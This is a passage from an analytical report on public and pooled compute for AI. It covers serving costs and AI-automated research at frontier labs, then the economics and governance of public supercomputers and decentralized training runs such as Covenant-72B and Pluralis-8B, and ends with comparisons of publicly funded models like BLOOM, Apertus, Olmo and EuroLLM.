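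Serving a popular model takes compute that training budgets often leave out. If ten million people each exchanged 10,000 tokens a day with a dense model of 70 billion parameters, the service would need 1.4 × 10²² FLOP a day, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Chips tend to run well below their training speed when they generate text. At an assumed 10% of peak speed, the service would need about 1,600 H100s running day and night, or 30% of Isambard-AI, before any allowance for busy hours. A country could afford that, but it would have to take the chips from researchers or buy more. If it published the weights instead, companies and other countries could serve the model at their own expense.

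Lockwood's objection holds for the plan he was attacking, in which the state builds and staffs everything from data centres to applications. It is much weaker against public compute for universities, whose researchers already have jobs and the necessary skills, so these programmes do not need to outbid OpenAI for staff. However, they are also not trying to build systems like OpenAI's.

### When AI does the research

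The arguments so far treat research staff as people. If AI systems can do research, a developer can turn chips into researchers, and the advantage in compute becomes an advantage in labour too. Korinek and Vipra describe the result as an intelligence feedback loop: the laboratory with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one, so its lead grows. The argument needs three premises:

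1. AI systems can do a substantial part of AI research.
2. The leading companies have the best systems and the most chips to run them on.
3. What those systems discover stays inside the company for long enough to matter.

The leaders will therefore improve faster than everyone else, and a fixed amount of public compute will matter less each year.

The best measurement bearing on the first premise comes from Anthropic, which released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 to show the public how fast AI is taking over its own development. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for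 July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is one step below full autonomy and means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The share Claude led rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Nothing had reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

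A share of tasks does not translate directly into speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went on as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times faster. It would go 1.8 times faster if 90% of it went twice as fast. Both results treat a share of tasks as if it were a share of time. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, which is compatible with either result. Human review of code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each remaining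 human step limits the gain in the same way, though the company is working to remove those steps.

In the delay formula, automated research raises G, the leader's growth rate. If G doubled from 10 to 20 and the follower's g stayed at 3.56, the follower would still wait 5.4 years to reach today's frontier, but each further year of progress at the frontier would add 1.4 years to the delay instead of 0.8. If the discoveries leaked or the companies published them, g would rise too and much of the difference would disappear. Followers can also rent the leaders' models or download weaker ones and use them in their own research, so the second premise is a matter of degree.

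This is the most serious argument for the coming years, because a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months leaves little time for public programmes that take years to plan and build. But Korinek and Vipra expect the leader to pull away only if the difficulty of making new discoveries does not rise too quickly. As remedies, they suggest compulsory sharing of research results and fast access for outsiders to the companies' best tools. Neither is a form of compute, and a government that relied on chips alone would leave the loop in place.

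### Control by users and control by the state

Even if outsiders became very capable, a political objection would remain, because being able to use a machine is different from having a say over it. Garrido-Merchán writes that the compute bottleneck "can be relieved without being democratized", and bases this objection on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied shared irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, and found that such resources can last for centuries under rules their users make for themselves. One of the eight principles she drew from the lasting cases is that users can change the rules, which public compute programmes mostly don't allow.

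He takes the argument further by dividing AI into five layers: energy, compute, data, models, and the shared knowledge and tests by which people judge models. Holding one layer in common protects it only until someone takes private control of another. A company may sell a model trained on a public machine, and a data cooperative may have to rent chips from the firms it wanted to escape. He concludes that arrangements last when they cover several layers. BLOOM came closest among finished models, and it covered the energy layer too, with a published account of its carbon footprint.

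Sitaraman and Pascal would reply that a public body, unlike a company, answers to voters. That difference is real, but it gives the individual user little control, since hardly anyone votes on a supercomputer's allocation rules. A stronger reply is that people benefit from many public services without governing them. A biologist who gets 100,000 chip-hours still chooses her own question, and library readers can learn from the books without a seat on the board. Garrido-Merchán's argument succeeds as a claim about power over AI. It would fail if he extended it to say that access without control is worth little, but he does not.

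The opposite worry is that public compute gives the state too much power. Scholars in Ostrom's tradition are wary of central planners as well as companies, and Garrido-Merchán cites the political scientist James Scott, who argued that central schemes fail when they override local knowledge. The advocates of a public option whom Lockwood quotes concede that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected personal data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI. Lockwood responds that such rules should bind companies as well.

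Public compute could make a state dangerous even if, as the earlier arguments claim, it is too small to affect the balance with companies. This is because surveillance depends more on absolute capability than on rank. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages needs a good enough model and the chips to run it, and it can have both while being several years behind OpenAI. It can then use its police, courts and other powers to act on what it finds. The danger therefore depends more on who may use the public machine, and who oversees them, than on the machine's size.

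The effect of public compute also depends on how closely the state and the companies work together. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* summarises a study of nine countries by Sitaraman and Karun Parek that distinguishes outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. If a government and its largest AI company share data centres and aims, new public money adds to the concentration of power that it was supposed to offset. Lockwood's preference for partnership therefore risks dependence on companies, while the advocates' preference for independence risks an unchecked state.

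### What only data can settle

Economic theory does not settle whether AI increases or reduces competition. *AI and the Economy* (2026) observes that AI lowers barriers for new firms but also creates economies of scale that favour large ones. A company's high share of the chips also does not prove that it can charge what it likes or keep others out. According to the economic literature reviewed in *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026), concentration can mean that efficient firms have won customers fairly, and judgments about market power often depend on how the market is defined.

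Several of the disputes above depend on quantities that have to be measured. One is the followers' own g. The trends behind the values of 3.56 and 10 come from image classifiers and frontier developers, and a group using a shared public machine or hundreds of home computers may get less useful training out of each chip. Another is the number of researchers who would stay outside industry if they had enough compute, which would settle much of the disagreement between Lockwood and the advocates. For automated research, the key quantity is the gap between the speed-up inside the leading companies and the speed-up available to someone who rents or downloads a model. Anthropic has begun to measure the first, but finding out whether the gap is growing would require a comparable series for universities and public laboratories.

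## Experiments in training models over the internet with pooled computers

Pools of separately owned computers have trained language models of up to 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. These experiments give a first measure of how much useful training a pool gets from each chip, and they show who controls a run that many people contribute to.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

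Most large training runs use data parallelism. In its simplest form, each machine holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how each parameter should change. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. They repeat this exchange at every training step, and no machine can begin the next step until the exchange is finished.

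At 32 bits per number, the gradient of a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 288 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Uploading the gradient once at that speed would take

(72 × 10⁹ × 32 bits) ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 38,400 seconds, or about 10.7 hours

Epoch AI estimates that a full training run for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 235,000 such exchanges. At eight days each, they would take some 5,000 years. In a data centre, an exchange takes seconds, because data moves at tens of gigabytes a second between machines and hundreds between chips in the same machine.

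Ordinary training also depends on a stable set of machines, because one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Even professionally run clusters break down often. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, but a pool whose members come and go all day would spend much of its time restarting.

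### Fewer exchanges and smaller messages

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method that makes exchanges much rarer. A round of training has four steps:

1. All machines start from the same parameters.
2. Each machine trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each machine sends the others the difference between the parameters it started with and those it has now.
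4. The machines average these differences, update the shared parameters and begin the next round.

With 500 local steps per round, the machines exchange data 500 times less often. Douillard and colleagues found that this only slightly reduced the quality of the model. But the copies drift apart while they train alone, and the damage grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight costs as much quality as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further factor of eight costs the same again, the penalty for 10,000 machines is

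1.5^(ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 6

A pool of 10,000 machines would then do the work of fewer than 1,700. This estimate is extrapolated from tests with only eight machines, so the real penalty could be quite different.

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, also shrinks each message. A machine sends only the largest changes, at very low precision, and stores the rest for later rounds. Let θ be the shared parameters at the start of a round, θ_r the parameters that machine r reaches after its local steps, and e_r the remainder it has stored from earlier rounds. Lidin and colleagues give the method as follows:

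Δ_r = θ − θ_r

Δ̂_r = Q(Top-k(β × e_r + Δ_r))

new e_r = β × e_r + Δ_r − Δ̂_r

new θ = θ − α × (average of Δ̂_r over all R machines)

Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block of numbers and sets the others to zero. Q rounds those k entries to a few bits. The factor β, which was 0.95 for Covenant-72B, gradually shrinks old remainders, and α sets how far the shared model moves towards the average.

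Because the machine stores the remainder, it eventually sends small but persistent changes. Suppose a parameter should change by 0.3 in every round, but a change has to exceed 1 to be among the largest in its block. After the first round the machine stores 0.3. In the second round the total is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585, in the third it is 0.856, and in the fourth it is 1.113, so the machine sends it.

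For Covenant-72B, each block had 4,096 numbers, and a machine sent the 64 largest. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2¹² = 4,096. The compression was therefore

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

This cuts the upload time at 60 Mbps from 10.7 hours to about 4.4 minutes. Each round also contained 30 local steps, so traffic per step fell by a factor of nearly 4,400.

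Lidin and colleagues report that a round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the machines computed 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give, 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down. At those speeds, a compressed update takes 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the updates of 17 participants takes another nine minutes. The participants' connections may have been faster than the stated limits, or the speeds may be in megabytes per second instead of megabits. If the stated speeds were right, the machines would have computed about 64% of the time, which is still workable.

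### Splitting the layers among machines

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant holds a copy of the whole model. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the parameters and the two running averages that a common training algorithm keeps for each of them take up 864 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. No home computer has that much graphics memory, which helps explain why Covenant-72B's organisers expected each participant to provide at least eight B200 GPUs.

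The company Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Avraham and colleagues divided the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages, with several machines holding copies of each stage. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, passes the result to one in the second, and so on to the last, which calculates the error. The corrections then travel back through the same machines. The program gives more work to faster machines and skips those that stop responding. Each participant's chip needed only 24 gigabytes of memory.

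This creates a different communication problem, because intermediate results must cross the internet between stages. Pluralis-8B represented each token by 5,120 numbers and processed 4,096 tokens at a time, which makes about 671 megabits per crossing. Sending that would take 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbps, the slowest connection the organisers allowed, while a machine in a middle stage typically needed less than 0.3 seconds for its calculation. Avraham and colleagues therefore restricted the layers' outputs so that about 51 numbers were enough to reconstruct all 5,120 exactly, which cut the transfer to about 0.03 seconds. In their tests on a model with about a billion parameters, the restriction did not make training worse.

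Machines that hold the same stage must also stay in agreement. Every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter had its turn once in 400 steps. Training continued meanwhile, and simply overwriting a parameter with the average would have erased what the machine had just learned. Instead, each machine added the difference between the average and the value it had submitted:

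new value = current value + (average − submitted value)

If a machine submitted 2.0, the average came back as 2.2 and the machine had meanwhile moved to 2.1, its new value was 2.3.

Layer-splitting becomes easier as models grow. If the number of values per token doubles, the traffic between stages doubles but the calculation within a stage roughly quadruples, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. However, a larger model may also need more stages, and each extra transfer between stages adds delay.

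### What the pooled runs produced

The table compares four runs that trained models from scratch. In approved runs, the organizers chose participants in advance, while in open runs outsiders could apply or join. Lidin and colleagues tested the first three models. The FLOP totals for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B come from the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware | MMLU score |
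|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved; up to 14 machines with eight H100s each | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open; about 17 at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Open; about 60 outside machines at a time, mostly with consumer chips | Judged by training loss |

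The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with DiLoCo, using 100 local steps per round and 8-bit messages. Its machines alternated between about 38 minutes of training and about eight minutes of exchanging updates. The model scored below Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues used, by margins ranging from slight to clear, with about 70% as much training compute. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall ability is close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period with similar training compute. Those comparisons suggest that pooling did little to reduce INTELLECT-1's ability.

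Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Nous Research's Consilience 40B from its first run, which had used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. It still scored lower on all seven benchmarks, and its 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing among four answers. The training data may explain part of the weakness, because it mixed web text, text in many languages and computer code, while the benchmarks test English.

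Covenant-72B's 67.1% on MMLU was therefore a large advance for pooled training, but the models it was compared with were old. LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6%. K2, the other large model in the comparison, scored 65.5%. It had 65 billion parameters, and the open research project LLM360 had trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in a data centre. Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and lost on four. Clark (2026), in his AI newsletter *ImportAI 449*, described Covenant-72B as a model that "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024". Its chat version, which was further trained on conversations, did better than LLaMA-2's on mathematics but worse on two tests of multi-step reasoning.

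The comparisons are also not controlled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differed in their data, training methods and the way they split text into tokens. Covenant-72B finished its training on higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, which improved its results on the harder tasks and slightly lowered them on some of the easier ones. Lidin and colleagues suggest that differences in data explain most of the model's losses, but such differences could also explain its wins. The scores show that a pooled run can produce a working model of this size, but not how much better the same model would have been if trained in one data centre.

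Pluralis-8B was compared with a much more similar model. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and the technical report followed in July. Pluralis used only its own machines for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps, then admitted outside contributors. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model in a data centre on the same data, with the same restricted layers and sparse averaging. Over the 27,000 steps of the reference run, the reference model's training loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, was slightly lower than the pooled model's. Since both runs used the same compression, the difference reflects the effect of uneven and unreliable machines, not any reduction in quality from the compression itself.

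The pooled run processed about 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of its machines' rated capacity, 63% as many as a conventional run of a similar model on H100s. Avraham and colleagues put the pool's total rated capacity at 39,749 trillion operations a second, equal to about 40 H100s. The 330 contributed machines and those that Pluralis added therefore did the work of about 25 H100s in a data centre.

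Covenant-72B's participants kept their chips busy for more of the time, but about 30% of the updates they submitted had no effect on the model. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and the validator program accepted 16.9. The surplus allowed the organisers to reject bad updates and replace participants who left.

Such losses matter less than the small size of the pools. In the catch-up formula, an efficiency of 63% has the same effect as dividing compute by 1.6. For a follower whose effective compute grows 3.56-fold a year, this adds about four months to the wait for today's frontier. Even the sixfold penalty extrapolated for 10,000 machines would add less than a year and a half. Covenant-72B's roughly 17 participants had about 340 H100e between them, if a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, while Isambard-AI alone has 16 times as many.

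### Reinforcement learning with pooled machines

After pre-training, developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average. For example, if right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

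This kind of training suits a pool because most participants only need to run the model. They occasionally download the latest parameters and send back text, which is far smaller than a gradient, and they don't need to synchronize with one another. The method also works when the attempts come from a model version that is a few steps out of date, so machines can keep generating text while new parameters arrive.

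Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It discarded groups of attempts that all had the same score, so participants had to generate more attempts. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The run shows that a pool can do much of the work of post-training, the stages after pre-training. But it started from a model that a large firm had already paid to pre-train, so it isn't evidence that pools can build such models from scratch. Prime Intellect used pooled machines for INTELLECT-2 and the model before it, but trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place.

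### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs of 2026

In December 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast of how far pooled training could grow. The largest pooled runs up to then had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. However, their scale had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled runs would gain a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 on the frontier every year, and the time to catch up would be

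ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. In either case, pooled runs would catch up after the end of 2030, and only if they kept growing 20-fold a year until then.

In the forecast, slow connections are a smaller obstacle than the supply of machines. Epoch AI calculated that sending fewer numbers at lower precision would let a pool train a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1 over the same connections. If the amount of training text grew in proportion, the run would use 64 times as much compute. Covenant-72B, already in training at the time, supported the estimate of model size, with 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1. But it trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times as much compute.

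To judge how many machines a pool might attract, Epoch AI looked at the largest existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computer time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about the scale of the original GPT-4's training. The comparison is generous because it assumes that the peak lasted all 100 days and that the machines lost no time communicating.

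Bitcoin's computers and their supporting equipment are worth about $30 billion. They can't train language models, but the same money would buy an AI data centre with about one gigawatt of power, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin shows how much separate owners will invest when they expect a profit. A pool that pays its participants would have to offer comparable returns and compete for AI chips with companies that can use them more efficiently in one place.

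Idle AI chips are a third possible source. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at the time to be the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data centre had less than 2%. Even a small fraction of the rest would exceed any pool so far. But a chip that is idle for a few hours between its owner's jobs can't easily hold part of a model for weeks, and the owner may prefer to rent it out.

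Epoch AI concluded from Folding@home and Bitcoin that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and suggested that their rapid growth could therefore last three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years, so pools would run out of machines well before the five years they need to catch up. This makes the case against a catch-up this decade stronger than Epoch AI presents it.

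Epoch AI also seems to have overestimated the largest pool. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. At that speed, pre-training Covenant-72B would have taken about six days. The settings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply a much slower speed. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps per round. With an average of 16.9 participants, that makes about 200 million tokens per round, and a round lasted just over 21 minutes. The run would have taken about 80 days at about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, more than 4,000 times less than the data centre.

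Pooled runs in 2026 have so far fallen short of the trend. 20-fold growth from Consilience 40B's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP would bring the largest pooled run to about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B was only 1.7 times as large as Consilience 40B, and Pluralis-8B was smaller than INTELLECT-1. If nobody finishes a bigger pooled run this year and frontier runs grow fivefold, the gap will widen from about 1,000-fold to about 3,000-fold. One year is too short to rule out a return to the trend, since a single large run could make up the shortfall.

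BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network used to train Covenant-72B was preparing a trillion-parameter model, to be ready in about four weeks. BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers, so it is not a disinterested source. If the model used all its parameters on every token and trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, the run would need 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the trend requires. To finish in four weeks, the network would have to sustain 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, 40 times Covenant-72B's speed and more than Folding@home's peak. A model that used only some of its parameters on each token would need less compute. It is unclear whether the run took place.

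Epoch AI nevertheless expects pooled models to stay a moderate distance behind the frontier, because better chips and algorithms make any given capability cheaper. Pools may therefore lag the frontier by less than the gap in compute suggests. Training across many sites would also complicate any rule that relies on large data centres to identify who is building advanced models.

### Who supplies the machines

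Early pools relied on volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one whose members completed a training run in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken more than three months on a standard machine with eight Nvidia V100s. Such groups can do a lot with small models, but a single machine is a modest standard of comparison.

Pluralis-8B attracted more people than it could use. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses from which someone tried to join, and 208 of them got in at least once. The organisers allowed only about 60 outside machines at a time, and the run reached that limit within two days. Admitting more machines would not necessarily have meant more training, because more copies of a stage are harder to keep in agreement, and some of the operations that machines used to find one another took nine to ten times as long once outsiders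 joined.

Many of the participants' machines were more powerful than ordinary home computers. The typical one had 504 gigabytes of main memory and could download at 703 Mbps. More than a fifth used the L40S, a chip made for data centres. Some of the owners were probably companies, laboratories or people renting servers. When many machines left at once around training step 40,000, Avraham and colleagues thought one operator might have withdrawn them or a provider might have failed. A pool open to anyone can therefore still depend heavily on a few suppliers.

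Covenant-72B paid its participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network whose branches, called subnets, reward contributors with digital tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. Payment made it possible to ask each participant for eight expensive chips, but it also gave them a reason to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update. The validator program therefore checked whether an update improved the model more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. Paying in digital tokens makes the supply of chips depend on the token's price, which can fall suddenly. When Lidin and colleagues had fewer participants than planned, they had to change the training schedule to get through the planned amount of training text.

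### Who controls the runs

Pluralis kept most of the control over Pluralis-8B. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages. The company's machines ran the first and last stages, which supplied 30% of the pool's rated capacity. They also ran some copies of each middle stage, and only they calculated the averages that kept the copies in agreement. Pluralis also decided who could join and could remove participants by refusing to renew their credentials. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", though they hope to remove that dependence in future. The contributors held only the middle layers, so they could not have assembled a working model without the company's parts.

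Every participant in the Covenant-72B training run had the whole model, and Covenant AI published its parameters under a permissive licence, so anyone can continue to use the model whatever happens to the company. The run still depended on Cloudflare, whose storage participants used to exchange updates, and on Bittensor, which provided the reward system.

A dispute over that system broke out within weeks of the model's release. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it while presenting it as free of central control. Dare said three people formally managed upgrades but Steeves effectively controlled them. He also accused Steeves of suspending rewards to Covenant AI's subnets and of selling tokens to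 pressure the company. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied the specific charges the next day. He said that he could not suspend rewards and had no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He also said that he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because they were not running, and that the sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three managers.

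The public statements don't settle who was right about the managers. But Steeves's own account confirms that token trading changes how much a subnet receives, so large holders can influence which projects get compute. This makes a paid pool more like a company with major shareholders than a commons. Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere and announce new projects soon, but what it has built since is unclear. Bittensor's remaining community renamed the subnet Teutonic and took over the plans for a larger model.

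A pool of public institutions would avoid some of these problems. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations, is trying to organise one through *Project Tapestry*. It called a founding workshop in Paris in May 2026, inviting governments, universities, cloud companies and national computing centres to plan a shared training run in which each participant keeps its own infrastructure.

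Linking a few large machines wastes much less computing power than linking thousands of small ones. If eight countries each contributed a machine the size of Isambard-AI, they would have about 43,600 chips in total. These would do the work of about 29,000 chips in one place, assuming the 1.5-fold penalty measured for eight DiLoCo participants. In 100 days they could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, some 200 times the total used to train Covenant-72B. But each country would have to turn away nearly all of its machine's other users for more than three months, and all eight would have to agree on what model to train and who could use it.

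## Models built on public or donated compute, and how they compare with the frontier

Most of the best-known models from groups outside the large firms were each trained on a single large machine that a company lent or a government owned. The earliest of these models date from 2021, so there is enough history to judge whether such groups are catching up with the frontier.

### Lent chips and a French grant

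In June 2021 EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who had met online a year earlier, released GPT-J. Google lent the group 256 TPU cores for about five weeks through the TPU Research Cloud. EleutherAI trained the 6-billion-parameter model on 402 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection it had compiled and published. Anyone could download the weights and use them commercially.

The best model of the day was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-J scored 69.7% and GPT-3 scored 76.2%. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 70.3%. The volunteers had nearly matched OpenAI's model of similar size in about a year, but they lacked the compute to train one 29 times larger, the size of the full GPT-3.

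EleutherAI's next large model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, supplied 96 Nvidia A100s for about 1,830 hours. With 20.6 billion parameters, it was then the largest dense model whose weights anyone could download. It scored 72.0% on LAMBADA, against 76.6% for Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. CoreWeave has since become one of OpenAI's main suppliers, and a company has less reason to lend chips when demand to rent them is high. Still, the two loans had a large effect for their size. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) dates the growth of open language models from the release of GPT-J.

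BLOOM, which BigScience released in July 2022, used far more compute. The French state gave the project the use of 384 A100s on its Jean Zay supercomputer for about three and a half months, a grant worth roughly €3 million. BigScience trained the model on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. This took about 1.2 times as much compute as training GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier.

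Even so, BLOOM's scores were disappointing. When researchers at Stanford University tested many models in the same way, BLOOM got about 30% on MMLU, compared with about 42% for the original GPT-3 and 25% for guessing. Google's PaLM, the strongest model of spring 2022, had reached 69% in Google's own tests. Training on many languages probably lowered BLOOM's score somewhat, since MMLU is in English.

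BigScience also had bad luck with its timing. In March 2022, weeks after BLOOM's training had begun, DeepMind published evidence that a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. BLOOM had about two. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

N = √(3.9 × 10²³ ÷ 120) ≈ 57 billion

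DeepMind's result implies that the French grant would have been better used to train a model a third of BLOOM's size on three times as much text. GPT-3 and PaLM were also too large for the amount of text they were trained on, so this does not explain why BLOOM scored below them. OpenAI and Google could correct the mistake in their next training runs, but BigScience had only one grant.

### Apertus on the Alps supercomputer

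Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. The centre's Alps machine has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI. The Swiss telecommunications company Swisscom (2025) reports that CSCS put more than 10 million chip-hours into Apertus and a set of field-specific models, and that the board overseeing the federal universities also provided money.

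The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its main run used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips at a time and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $9 million to $18 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip therefore did

(6.74 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second

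That is about 32% of an H100's peak speed, at the lower end of the usual range for large runs. The true figure is a little lower, because the 6 million hours don't include failures and downtime.

The Swiss engineers worked hard for that efficiency. In early runs, slow storage and a faulty Nvidia driver made training speed vary widely, and an operating system fault crashed whole machines. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, the engineers' account, calls help from Nvidia and HPE, the machine's manufacturer, "instrumental to the success of this effort". The state owned the machine but still needed its suppliers to make it work at this scale.

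In July 2026 ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 of Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. For about two weeks, Apertus could train only at night and at weekends because another project needed the whole of Alps. Such interruptions are normal on a machine shared by a whole country's scientists, but a company would be unlikely to accept them while developing its main product.

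### Olmo and EuroLLM

The Allen Institute for AI started its Olmo project in May 2023 and has released a new generation about once a year since February 2024, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). The third generation, released in November 2025, has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call a later version of the larger model the strongest fully open reasoning model so far. Training it took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 1.4 million chip-hours.

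The support from Nvidia and NSF came too late to provide those chips, since the new cluster has been running only since May 2026. The institute's newest language models, released on 30 November 2026, are much smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest took about a week to train on 128 Nvidia B300 chips. The institute says researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware, so Olmicro is a poor guide to how large a model the new cluster could train.

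The European Union's clearest example is EuroLLM-22B, which a group of universities and companies released in December 2025. They trained it on about 4 trillion tokens using MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona that belongs to the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The model covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others.

Xu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to test the base versions of these models, which have not yet been trained for conversation. Their comparison included Marin, which a Stanford-led project trained on chips lent by Google, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. All scores are percentages.

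| Model | MMLU | Global-MMLU (exam questions in many languages) | Average for reasoning, mathematics and code | Average for everyday multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 61.8 | 56.3 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 67.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 62.9 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
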